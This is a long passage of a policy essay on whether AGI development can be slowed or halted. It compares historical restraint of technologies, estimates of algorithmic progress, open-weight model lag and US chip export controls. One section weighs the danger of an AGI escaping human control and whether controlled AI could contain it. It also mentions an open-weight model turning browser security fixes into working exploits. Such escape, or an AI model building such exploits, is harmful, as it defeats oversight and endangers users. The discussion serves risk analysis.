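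Britain tried for decades to keep its textile technology at home. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen, and it later extended the ban to other machinery. It also made it a crime for skilled workers to take their trade abroad. Customs officers searched cargo, and courts could fine or imprison offenders, but workers could still leave with what they had memorized. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States without revealing his trade. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened the first such mill in England.

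Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. By then foreign factories were making their own machines, and British machine makers wanted to sell to them. Some of America's twenty-year lag probably reflects how little industry it had in the 1770s, so the bans may have caused a much shorter delay.

American limits on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, failed faster. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only software with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher using borrowed computers tried enough of them to find the right one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home were too long to crack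 this way.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, free software with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed the code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The U.S. government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have scrambled phone calls while letting officials listen in, but hardly anyone wanted it.

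Barnett and colleagues write that efforts to restrict encryption collapsed within five years and that the government prosecuted developers. The Clipper chip did fail that quickly, but the main export limits lasted until January 2000, and the most famous investigation, of Zimmermann, ended without charges. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export" keys designed to comply with those limits, and that attackers could exploit them. The policy did not keep strong encryption from foreigners, and it weakened the security of ordinary software for years.

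A model's weights can spread as Zimmermann's program did, and engineers can carry their skills to a rival as Slater did.

### Nuclear power and restraint by cost

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, even though nobody had banned nuclear power. The first two reactors it then approved, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

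Regulation raises the cost of a reactor directly, through extra equipment and paperwork, and indirectly, through delay. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a plant in equal yearly amounts and pays 10 per cent interest. If building takes five years, it will owe about $6.4 billion when the plant opens. If the same work takes ten years, it will owe about $8.4 billion. Investors who fear that the rules will change again during construction will want a higher return, which makes the delay even more expensive.

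It is hard to say how much regulation contributed to the decline of nuclear power in the United States. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public, and coal and gas were available as alternatives. France, by contrast, gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, and China is building dozens.

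For anyone who wants to slow AI, restraint by cost has the advantage of needing no police state. It also discourages projects that a government doesn't know about yet, since investors avoid the whole field. Delay would hurt an AI developer even more than a utility, because the developer's chips would become outdated while it waited for permission. But cost only deters people who expect modest profits. An extra $2 billion could make a power station unviable but would hardly deter a company that expected AGI to earn it hundreds of billions. The restraint also weakens when demand rises. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could reopen it, largely to supply data centres.

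### Comparing the cases with AI

The American security think tank CNAS (2022) points out that states have refrained from using certain weapons even in total war. It sees the useful question as why arms control works in some cases but not others. The table compares the cases on features that plausibly affect whether arms control works. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Advantage to a defector | Substitutes | Physical bottleneck | Visibility of violations | How long restraint held |
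|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection | Strong: enriched uranium or plutonium | Tests obvious, early work less so | 56 years under the treaty, with four new nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | Other weapons | Weak | Low | 51 years in force, with a huge Soviet breach |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific priority, later profit | Safer experiments | Weak | Fairly high, since scientists publish | 7 months, then rules |
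| Human cloning | Small and slow | Ordinary reproduction | Weak | High once someone announces a birth | 29 years so far |
| Edited babies | Small and slow | Embryo screening | Weak | High once someone announces a birth | About 6 years, then one known breach |
| Textile machinery | Large | Older methods, at higher cost | Weak: skilled workers could carry the designs | Low for knowledge, higher for machines | 69 years in law, about 20 in practice |
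| Strong encryption | Moderate to large | Weak encryption | None | Low | Under 10 years after free software appeared |
| AGI | Very large (disputed) | Narrower AI (disputed) | Strong for training, weak for copying | Mixed (disputed) | No general halt to measure |

AI's place in the first column depends on whether its owner could control it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who founded the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with a simple game that uses arbitrary numbers. Building reduces a player's payoff by 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p that everything is destroyed and each player loses 10. Building alone is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 9 − 20p, which is positive only if p is below 45 per cent. A nuclear bomb posed less danger of this kind to its owner because it would not make its own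 plans.

People also disagree about whether AGI has substitutes. natezsharpe favours a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to build systems that are autonomous, general or highly intelligent, perhaps two of these at once, but never all three. Such tools could design drugs and predict the shapes of proteins. If they provide most of what people want from AGI, people would lose little by forgoing it. Barnett and colleagues doubt that tools could compete, however. The tools have also become a less stable substitute, because developers keep making general models more autonomous in order to sell them.

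AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its need for scarce chips, whose export governments already restrict. The resemblance ends once someone has trained the model, because a country that steals a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, whereas a thief who steals the model's weights can skip training, the hardest step.

A large data centre is hard to hide, but from outside, a run that trains a dangerous model may look much like ordinary computing. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that physically destructive technologies have in some cases led to binding treaties, while worries about cyberwarfare have led to mostly non-binding rules. It groups AGI with the non-physical technologies, which, if right, would make a binding treaty less likely. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as data centres would place it closer to physical technologies such as uranium plants.

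### Does a large advantage always defeat restraint?

Barnett and colleagues claim that restraint fails when a technology brings a quick and overwhelming advantage. They regard nuclear weapons as the true test of this claim and point to the many countries that built and stockpiled them. Textile machinery and encryption both fit the claim.

Their claim does badly on that test as a prediction about individual countries. Experts in the 1960s considered the bomb an enormous advantage before they knew who would build it, so the outcome could not have influenced their rating. Yet most of the states that took an interest gave up. Pelopidas adds that as nuclear technology spread, a growing share of weapons projects failed, and the recent successes took longer than the early ones.

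The claim is stronger as a prediction about the world, because the most powerful countries all acquired nuclear weapons, and they are also the most likely to build AGI.

The table can also be read as showing that bottlenecks matter most when a technology offers a large advantage. Restraint held poorly where the advantage was large and the bottleneck weak, as with machinery and encryption. Where the advantage was small, as with cloning, restraint mostly held without any bottleneck. Nuclear weapons combined a very large advantage with a strong bottleneck, and they spread slowly to a few states. If this reading is right, whether AGI can be restrained depends heavily on whether training it continues to need scarce equipment. But nuclear weapons are the only case in the table with both features, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

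Grace thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also observes that countries with quite different cultures often adopted similar caution without negotiating it, as with human genetic modification.

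Useful technologies can go undeveloped for years even when nobody is holding them back, she notes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing some 300,000 Americans a year.

Few of Grace's examples offered one country a quick way to dominate another, so Barnett and colleagues could accept most of them. She acknowledges that some of the weapons on her list may not be useful. Her list is stronger evidence against the broader view that profit alone makes a technology unstoppable. She also points out that people arguing about AI often treat a temporary obstacle as if it would cause no delay. British law may have delayed cotton mills in America, even though it didn't keep them out permanently.

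### The restraint nobody remembers

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint has worked because its successes are easy to miss. History books usually cover the weapons that treaties failed to stop, but give little space to those that committees cancelled. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union considered using to spread radiation. Maas has a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper investigation.

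A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose governments tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with 50. If historians wrote about 90 per cent of the failures and 20 per cent of the successes, their books would cover 45 failures and 10 successes. A careful reader would conclude that restraint fails 82 per cent of the time.

Experts can also resist good news. Pelopidas describes how American intelligence officials remained suspicious long after inspectors had verified that South Africa had dismantled its bombs. When invading troops found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, some experts suggested that Iraq had buried its weapons or moved them to Syria.

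But lists of technologies that were held back have a bias of their own, because the people who compile them are looking for examples of restraint. Maas includes the Tokugawa shoguns' long ban on firearms in Japan, French hovertrains, and electric cars, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly, he says, because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine. Electric cars' batteries were also heavy and soon ran flat. He also counts the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, but that programme had failed, so its end is weak evidence about whether a government would give up AI that works.

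Maas acknowledges that some projects on his list ended because officials thought they wouldn't work or would cost too much, and others because of infighting or diplomatic bargaining. He finds only a few in which fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive, and those few matter most for AGI. Secrecy can make restraint look more successful than it was, since nobody counts a breach they haven't discovered. In 1985, for example, the biological weapons convention would have looked as if it was working much better than it was.

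Maas also names three features that made past restraint easier and are weak or missing in AI. The abandoned projects often had long, uncertain development paths with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution often ran them, and the public sometimes found the idea repellent. The first difference is probably the most important, because a half-built nuclear-powered aircraft is useless, whereas a company can earn billions from a model that falls well short of AGI and use the money to develop the next one.

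### How much a few cases can prove

If we generously count three of six cases as successes and treat the six as a random sample of all attempts at restraint, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. But the cases are neither a random sample nor independent. natezsharpe notes that many of the successful agreements date from between 1963 and 1975, when the superpowers were unusually willing to cooperate. That period alone may have produced several of the successes.

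A taboo's long survival is also weaker evidence of its strength than it looks. There has been no confirmed birth of a cloned human in 29 years, but even if the chance of one had been 10 per cent every year, a run that long would still have happened about one time in twenty. The record is consistent with a taboo that will last for centuries, but it doesn't quite rule out a weaker one that has lasted this long by luck.

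A few cases of restraint are still enough to refute Healey's rule that every country able to build the bomb does so, and any general rule that people never give up a powerful technology. They also make it reasonable to expect that restraint could delay AGI or keep the number of builders small while the equipment remains scarce.

These historical cases offer much less support for preventing AGI permanently. No great power in the main cases gave up a technology that it expected to be decisive and that no one else had yet built. The closest cases on Maas's list are American plans for missile defences in space. Treaties and fear of the risks helped stop those plans, but so did doubts about whether the defences would work. Investors have far fewer such doubts about AI.

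## Measurements of how fast methods and abilities spread

Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because enriched uranium stayed hard to make. Scarce chips may not slow the spread of AI for as long, because better methods and cheaper hardware lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability each year. Researchers have tried to measure how fast this cost falls, and how long after a company launches a leading model people can download an equally good one.

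### How much compute better methods save

If a model needed 100 units of compute last year and an equally capable one needs 25 today, methods have improved fourfold. Estimates of the real figure vary widely, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. An earlier study of his, covering language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period.

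Ho now estimates the saving at about tenfold a year when every stage of training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

For many of these estimates, a researcher picks a level of ability, lists the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. Usually only a few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

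Other researchers fit an equation relating ability to compute and date. Ho assumed in his study that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025, when developers were also learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The median line shows a 16-fold fall in the compute requirement per year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement shows a 60-fold fall. The forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. That interval is wide enough to fit almost any policy conclusion, but even at its lower end the compute requirement would halve in a year.

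Much of this efficiency gain may come from better training data rather than new methods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model should be a million times more efficient. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the difference. Developers filter their text more carefully and increasingly use other models to write it. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute.

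That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. Some of the measured progress therefore depends on another developer having already trained a larger model. A group trying to build AGI in secret could use distillation to catch up with existing models, but it would have no teacher to take it beyond them.

### Savings that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small networks, with at most 29 million weights, and removed the improvements of the past decade one at a time. Together, the improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

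Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by changing the size of the networks. Before the transformer, language researchers mostly used LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to the compute developers were using in 2023 and got a factor of 352. With a better balance between network size and amount of text, and some smaller improvements, the total came to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and the better balance account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

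This is a long extrapolation, because the 2023 training runs used more than 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM experiments. The study also leaves out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened. But if the finding holds, small developers have gained much less from better methods than the headline figures imply. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the hardware did.

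The finding also complicates forecasts, because developers could switch from LSTMs to transformers only once. A common later design called a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency as developers add compute when it is compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer is a constant factor of two. So the compute needed for an ability first reached with a transformer may not fall as fast as the older trend suggests. However, the models in MIRI's analysis were nearly all transformers already, and the compute they needed still fell very quickly, probably in large part because of data and distillation.

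Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limiting the size of training runs could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, which supports the case for restraint. Some improvements look unimpressive in small tests and prove valuable only in large ones, so researchers without much compute might never notice them.

### What a fixed ability costs after a few years

Let C be the cost of training a model to some level of ability today. Each year better methods divide the compute required by a, and better hardware divides the price of compute by h. After t years the same ability costs

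C / (a·h)^t

For hardware, Gundlach and colleagues use Moore's law, the observation that chips roughly double in power every two years. At that rate, h is about 1.4, and chips become 32 times as powerful in a decade. The table starts from a training run costing $100 million. Its first two rows use round, illustrative rates, and the others use published estimates of a.

| Assumption about methods | a | Cost after 3 years | Cost after 5 years | Years until it costs $1 million |
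|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rate | 3 | $1.35 million | $77,000 | 3.2 |
| All research stopped | 1 | $36 million | $19 million | 13.7 |
| Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | $3.9 million | $455,000 | 4.3 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10 | $36,000 | $190 | 1.7 |

The $190 figure illustrates the risk of extending a rate for five years and is not a forecast. Still, the rows consistently show that while research continues, an ability that only a large company can afford becomes affordable for a small one in roughly two to four years. If research stopped completely, the same fall in cost would take almost fourteen years.

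The cost of matching GPT-2 can be used to check the illustrative rates. Karpathy, who wrote nanochat, estimates that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 in 2019. By early 2026 he had trained a model of the same quality for around $73, in about three hours on eight rented chips. Methods and hardware together had cut the cost 590-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The illustrative rates would have cut it to $1.87. GPT-2 was small even for its time, so the slower fall fits the finding that small models gain less. But $73 is only the record so far, and someone who tried harder might beat it.

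The formula covers a single successful training run. A developer also pays for staff, failed runs and many experiments, and these costs may not fall at the same rate. Using a model has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better methods.

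### How far open-weight models trail

Most people who want a capable model don't have to train one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, at 368.

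The lag falls when a new model is released, then grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights in November. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind at release.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so researchers can compare models without running them all on the same tests. From January to May 2026, open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to 2025. But Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag was six months.

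The real gap is probably larger. Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, and *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag of open models at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Companies also have unreleased models, which none of these comparisons include.

Results for particular skills fall in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examines how far these models lag in finding and exploiting software flaws. A British government institute put that lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to the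 others.

All these lags depend on companies choosing to publish their weights. If Moonshot and a few others stopped, the lag would lengthen at once, even if research continued unchanged. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how companies change their minds about whether to publish. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in 2024 calling open AI the path forward, and within two years Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model. Baidu moved from closed to open models. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, as Mozilla notes. Publishing weights is therefore one of the easier parts of diffusion to influence, although nobody can withdraw weights that are already public.

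### What DeepSeek did and did not show

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on many tests. Investors had heard that R1 cost less than $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

The $5.6 million figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model R1 was built on. The company counted 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run and priced them at $2 an hour. The report said this total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded R1's reasoning training, which DeepSeek later said cost about $300,000.

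DeepSeek's efficiency gain was roughly what the trend predicted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months later and scored higher with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much. That implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year, close to the older estimate of threefold. For R1, Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, and it considers many claims about how cheap R1 was overstated.

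DeepSeek's R1 did show how quickly a new idea can spread. OpenAI had kept its method for training reasoning models secret, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Knowing that something works helps a competitor decide to commit effort to it. Similarly, a small academic team had come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

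AI companies that are behind can catch up more easily than they can overtake the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways in which companies like these might make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying, and distillation. Richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and they can copy too, so only distillation clearly favours the poorer side. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

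Distillation also works less well as the student gets smaller. DeepSeek distilled R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, into several smaller models. The one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. A company that kept its best model to itself would prevent others from training on that model's outputs.

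For this reason, the lag cannot show what would happen if the leaders stopped. Companies that are four months behind now would probably catch up to where the leaders stopped within months. To go further, they would have to make and fund their own discoveries with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute. They might well succeed, but they would advance more slowly than they do now. Amodei's prediction that others would build the technology nearly as fast is well supported for companies with similar budgets, such as OpenAI and Google, but the evidence is much weaker for the companies behind them.

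### From the data centre to the desk

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared leading models with those that could run on a single top gaming chip costing less than $2,500. The models that ran on the chip could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are especially likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

Even so, developers had to train those small models in data centres and publish them, so a government could slow the spread to home computers by acting against a few publishers.

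### The frontier also moves

The leading companies are spending more even as old abilities get cheaper. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew fourfold a year. If the budget for the largest training run also grew fourfold a year from $100 million, it would reach $6.4 billion after three years, which only a few organisations could afford. By then, at the illustrative rates, the ability that originally cost $100 million would cost $1.35 million, which thousands of organisations could afford.

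Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the top score on the Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the average 8-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 equals about seven months of progress. Followers have to improve at the same rate to stay seven months behind, and Chinese models roughly have. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

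People on both sides of the argument can therefore quote accurate figures. Those who say that AI spreads uncontrollably usually mean a fixed ability, such as writing as well as GPT-4, while those who say that a few companies control it mean the best models at any given time. Whether those companies keep their lead depends mostly on who can get chips.

### Danger at a fixed level, or danger from being ahead

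Some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can still do so however good later models become. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In the illustrative case, a dangerous ability that cost $100 million to create can be reproduced five years later for less than the price of a luxury car. Society then has to prevent misuse by a growing number of people, or find a defence that works no matter who has the model.

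Other dangers depend on relative strength. A country with last year's AI is unlikely to conquer one with this year's, and a bank can use a newer model to find the flaws in its software before criminals find them with an older one. The spread of older abilities matters much less for these dangers, and may even help by stopping the leader from becoming too powerful.

Software security has elements of both. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each (summarised on its *Open-weight models* page). Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet delivered them to users. The attacks require a fixed level of skill, which anyone can now get by downloading the model. Attackers must also be fast, because the attacks stop working once a computer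 has the update. A lag of six or seven months between closed and open models helps defenders only if they use the better models during that time.

It is unclear which description fits AGI. If any AGI that escapes human control could cause a catastrophe, the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, and each new builder adds to it. Preventing that catastrophe would mean stopping every group able to build AGI, for as long as the cost of building it keeps falling. If well-controlled AI could contain a weaker AI that had escaped, the behaviour of the few leading companies would matter most, and a government could shape the outcome by regulating them. This second possibility is more comforting, but it requires the defenders to stay ahead and keep control of their own systems.

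### AI's part in the research

All these rates could change if AI takes over improving AI. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

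The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic has also acted as if this help matters. In November Amodei announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

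These statements can all be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came too late for the October report. The report is better evidence than his remarks on whether progress has accelerated, because it rests on a measurement, while an executive discussing new products has reasons to be enthusiastic. But one company's index is a crude measure and could miss the early part of an acceleration.

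Evidence from outside Google is also mixed. Epoch AI looked at the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Its *AI software progress* page reports that the share of working days on which contributors added a very large amount of work rose from about 2 per cent in spring 2025 to 8 per cent a year later. But when Epoch AI tried the best public models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

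Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating depends partly on r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, which makes it possible to run more than twice as many AI researchers, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. They also ignore the possibility that better methods need ever more compute to work, which would slow progress. In Epoch AI's survey, Ho thinks this kind of acceleration probably won't happen, but he gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

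Coordination is another possible limit. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI points out that even millions of AI researchers would have to divide up their work and put the pieces back together. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a split between observers who expect full automation and a rapid acceleration and those who see AI as one more software tool.

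Newcomers can make up for some of their inexperience by using a downloaded model a few months behind the best, but the leaders can run many more copies of better models, including unreleased ones. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter more in the next few years and thinks it could widen the gap in ability between leaders and newcomers even if the gap in compute stays the same.

AI assistance would also weaken a halt that covered only large training runs. People could still use the weights they had already downloaded to look for better methods on whatever chips they had. Suppose this improved methods by only 50 per cent a year, much less than any current estimate. The $100 million training run would then cost about $2.4 million after five years, instead of $19 million if research had stopped.

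## What controls on AI chips have achieved

Anyone trying to improve AI during a halt would still need chips for experiments. The American export controls on China, the largest attempt so far to restrain AI development, therefore concentrate on compute. Inspectors can count chips, but not methods or weights, and developers need many chips at once. OpenAI used about 25,000 to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and a training run in 2030 may need millions.

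### A supply chain with few makers

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, which supply data fast enough to keep the die busy. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic dies that Nvidia and nearly all of its Western competitors design. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the memory. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them.

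The United States can restrict most of the AI chip supply chain with the help of three other governments, all of which depend on it for security. Enriched uranium never had such a bottleneck, and even Pakistan and North Korea learned to make it themselves.

Nvidia has growing competition. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together, they had as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a standard unit. But a new designer doesn't widen the bottleneck much if its chips need the same factories and memory.

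### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself.

In December 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing power together probably had less than half of the world total. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The rest is used for things like choosing social media posts to show people, or belongs to cloud companies that rent it out. A government that watched only the leading developers would miss most of the chips, and a million H100-equivalents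 are enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

The biggest data centres are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. It cost about $35 billion, and its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is next with 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028.

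Epoch AI gets these figures from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has no power to inspect sites, so a government could presumably do better. Smaller sites are harder to find. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the sites tracked in March 2026 held only 26 per cent of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI doubts that it has missed many of the largest.

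### How something so centralised could be inevitable

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti applies his question about centralisation to countries as well as companies. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons once looked far more certain. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb, and even North Korea eventually built one, whereas only the United States and China are competing at the frontier of AI. He adds that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation.

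A determinist can answer that AI is centralised only at the frontier, since older abilities soon become affordable to many more organisations. Borretti's argument still holds in a weaker form. A government that wants to stop the most advanced work has only a few companies to deal with for some years, but it can't count on that lasting.

The motives of the two leading countries are a bigger difficulty. They have more to gain from AI than anyone else. Neither has a stronger country to protect it or make it stop, as most of the states that gave up their nuclear ambitions did. An agreement between two countries is simpler to negotiate than one between thirty, but it fails if either refuses.

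Borretti may also underestimate the industry's influence. A former Commerce Department official says in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia and Huang, then its chief executive, were "key drivers" of the case for selling chips to China. For much of 2025 and 2026, American policy moved toward allowing those sales. Nvidia sells chips rather than models, but its customers are among the richest companies in the world and have at least as much reason to lobby.

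### What the United States restricted, and when

The US government put the Chinese technology company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of all advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them (BIS, 2023). Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips that stayed within the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. BIS tightened the limits to cover these chips in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another compliant chip, the H20. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls (BIS, 2024).

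In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended its chip licensing rules to the whole world and put new controls on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The rule was never really put into practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements.

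The Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. It stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July (Becher, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*). Chinese regulators then banned their own companies from buying the H20, apparently to help domestic chipmakers, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which was more powerful than any AI chip the United States had previously let China buy (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*).

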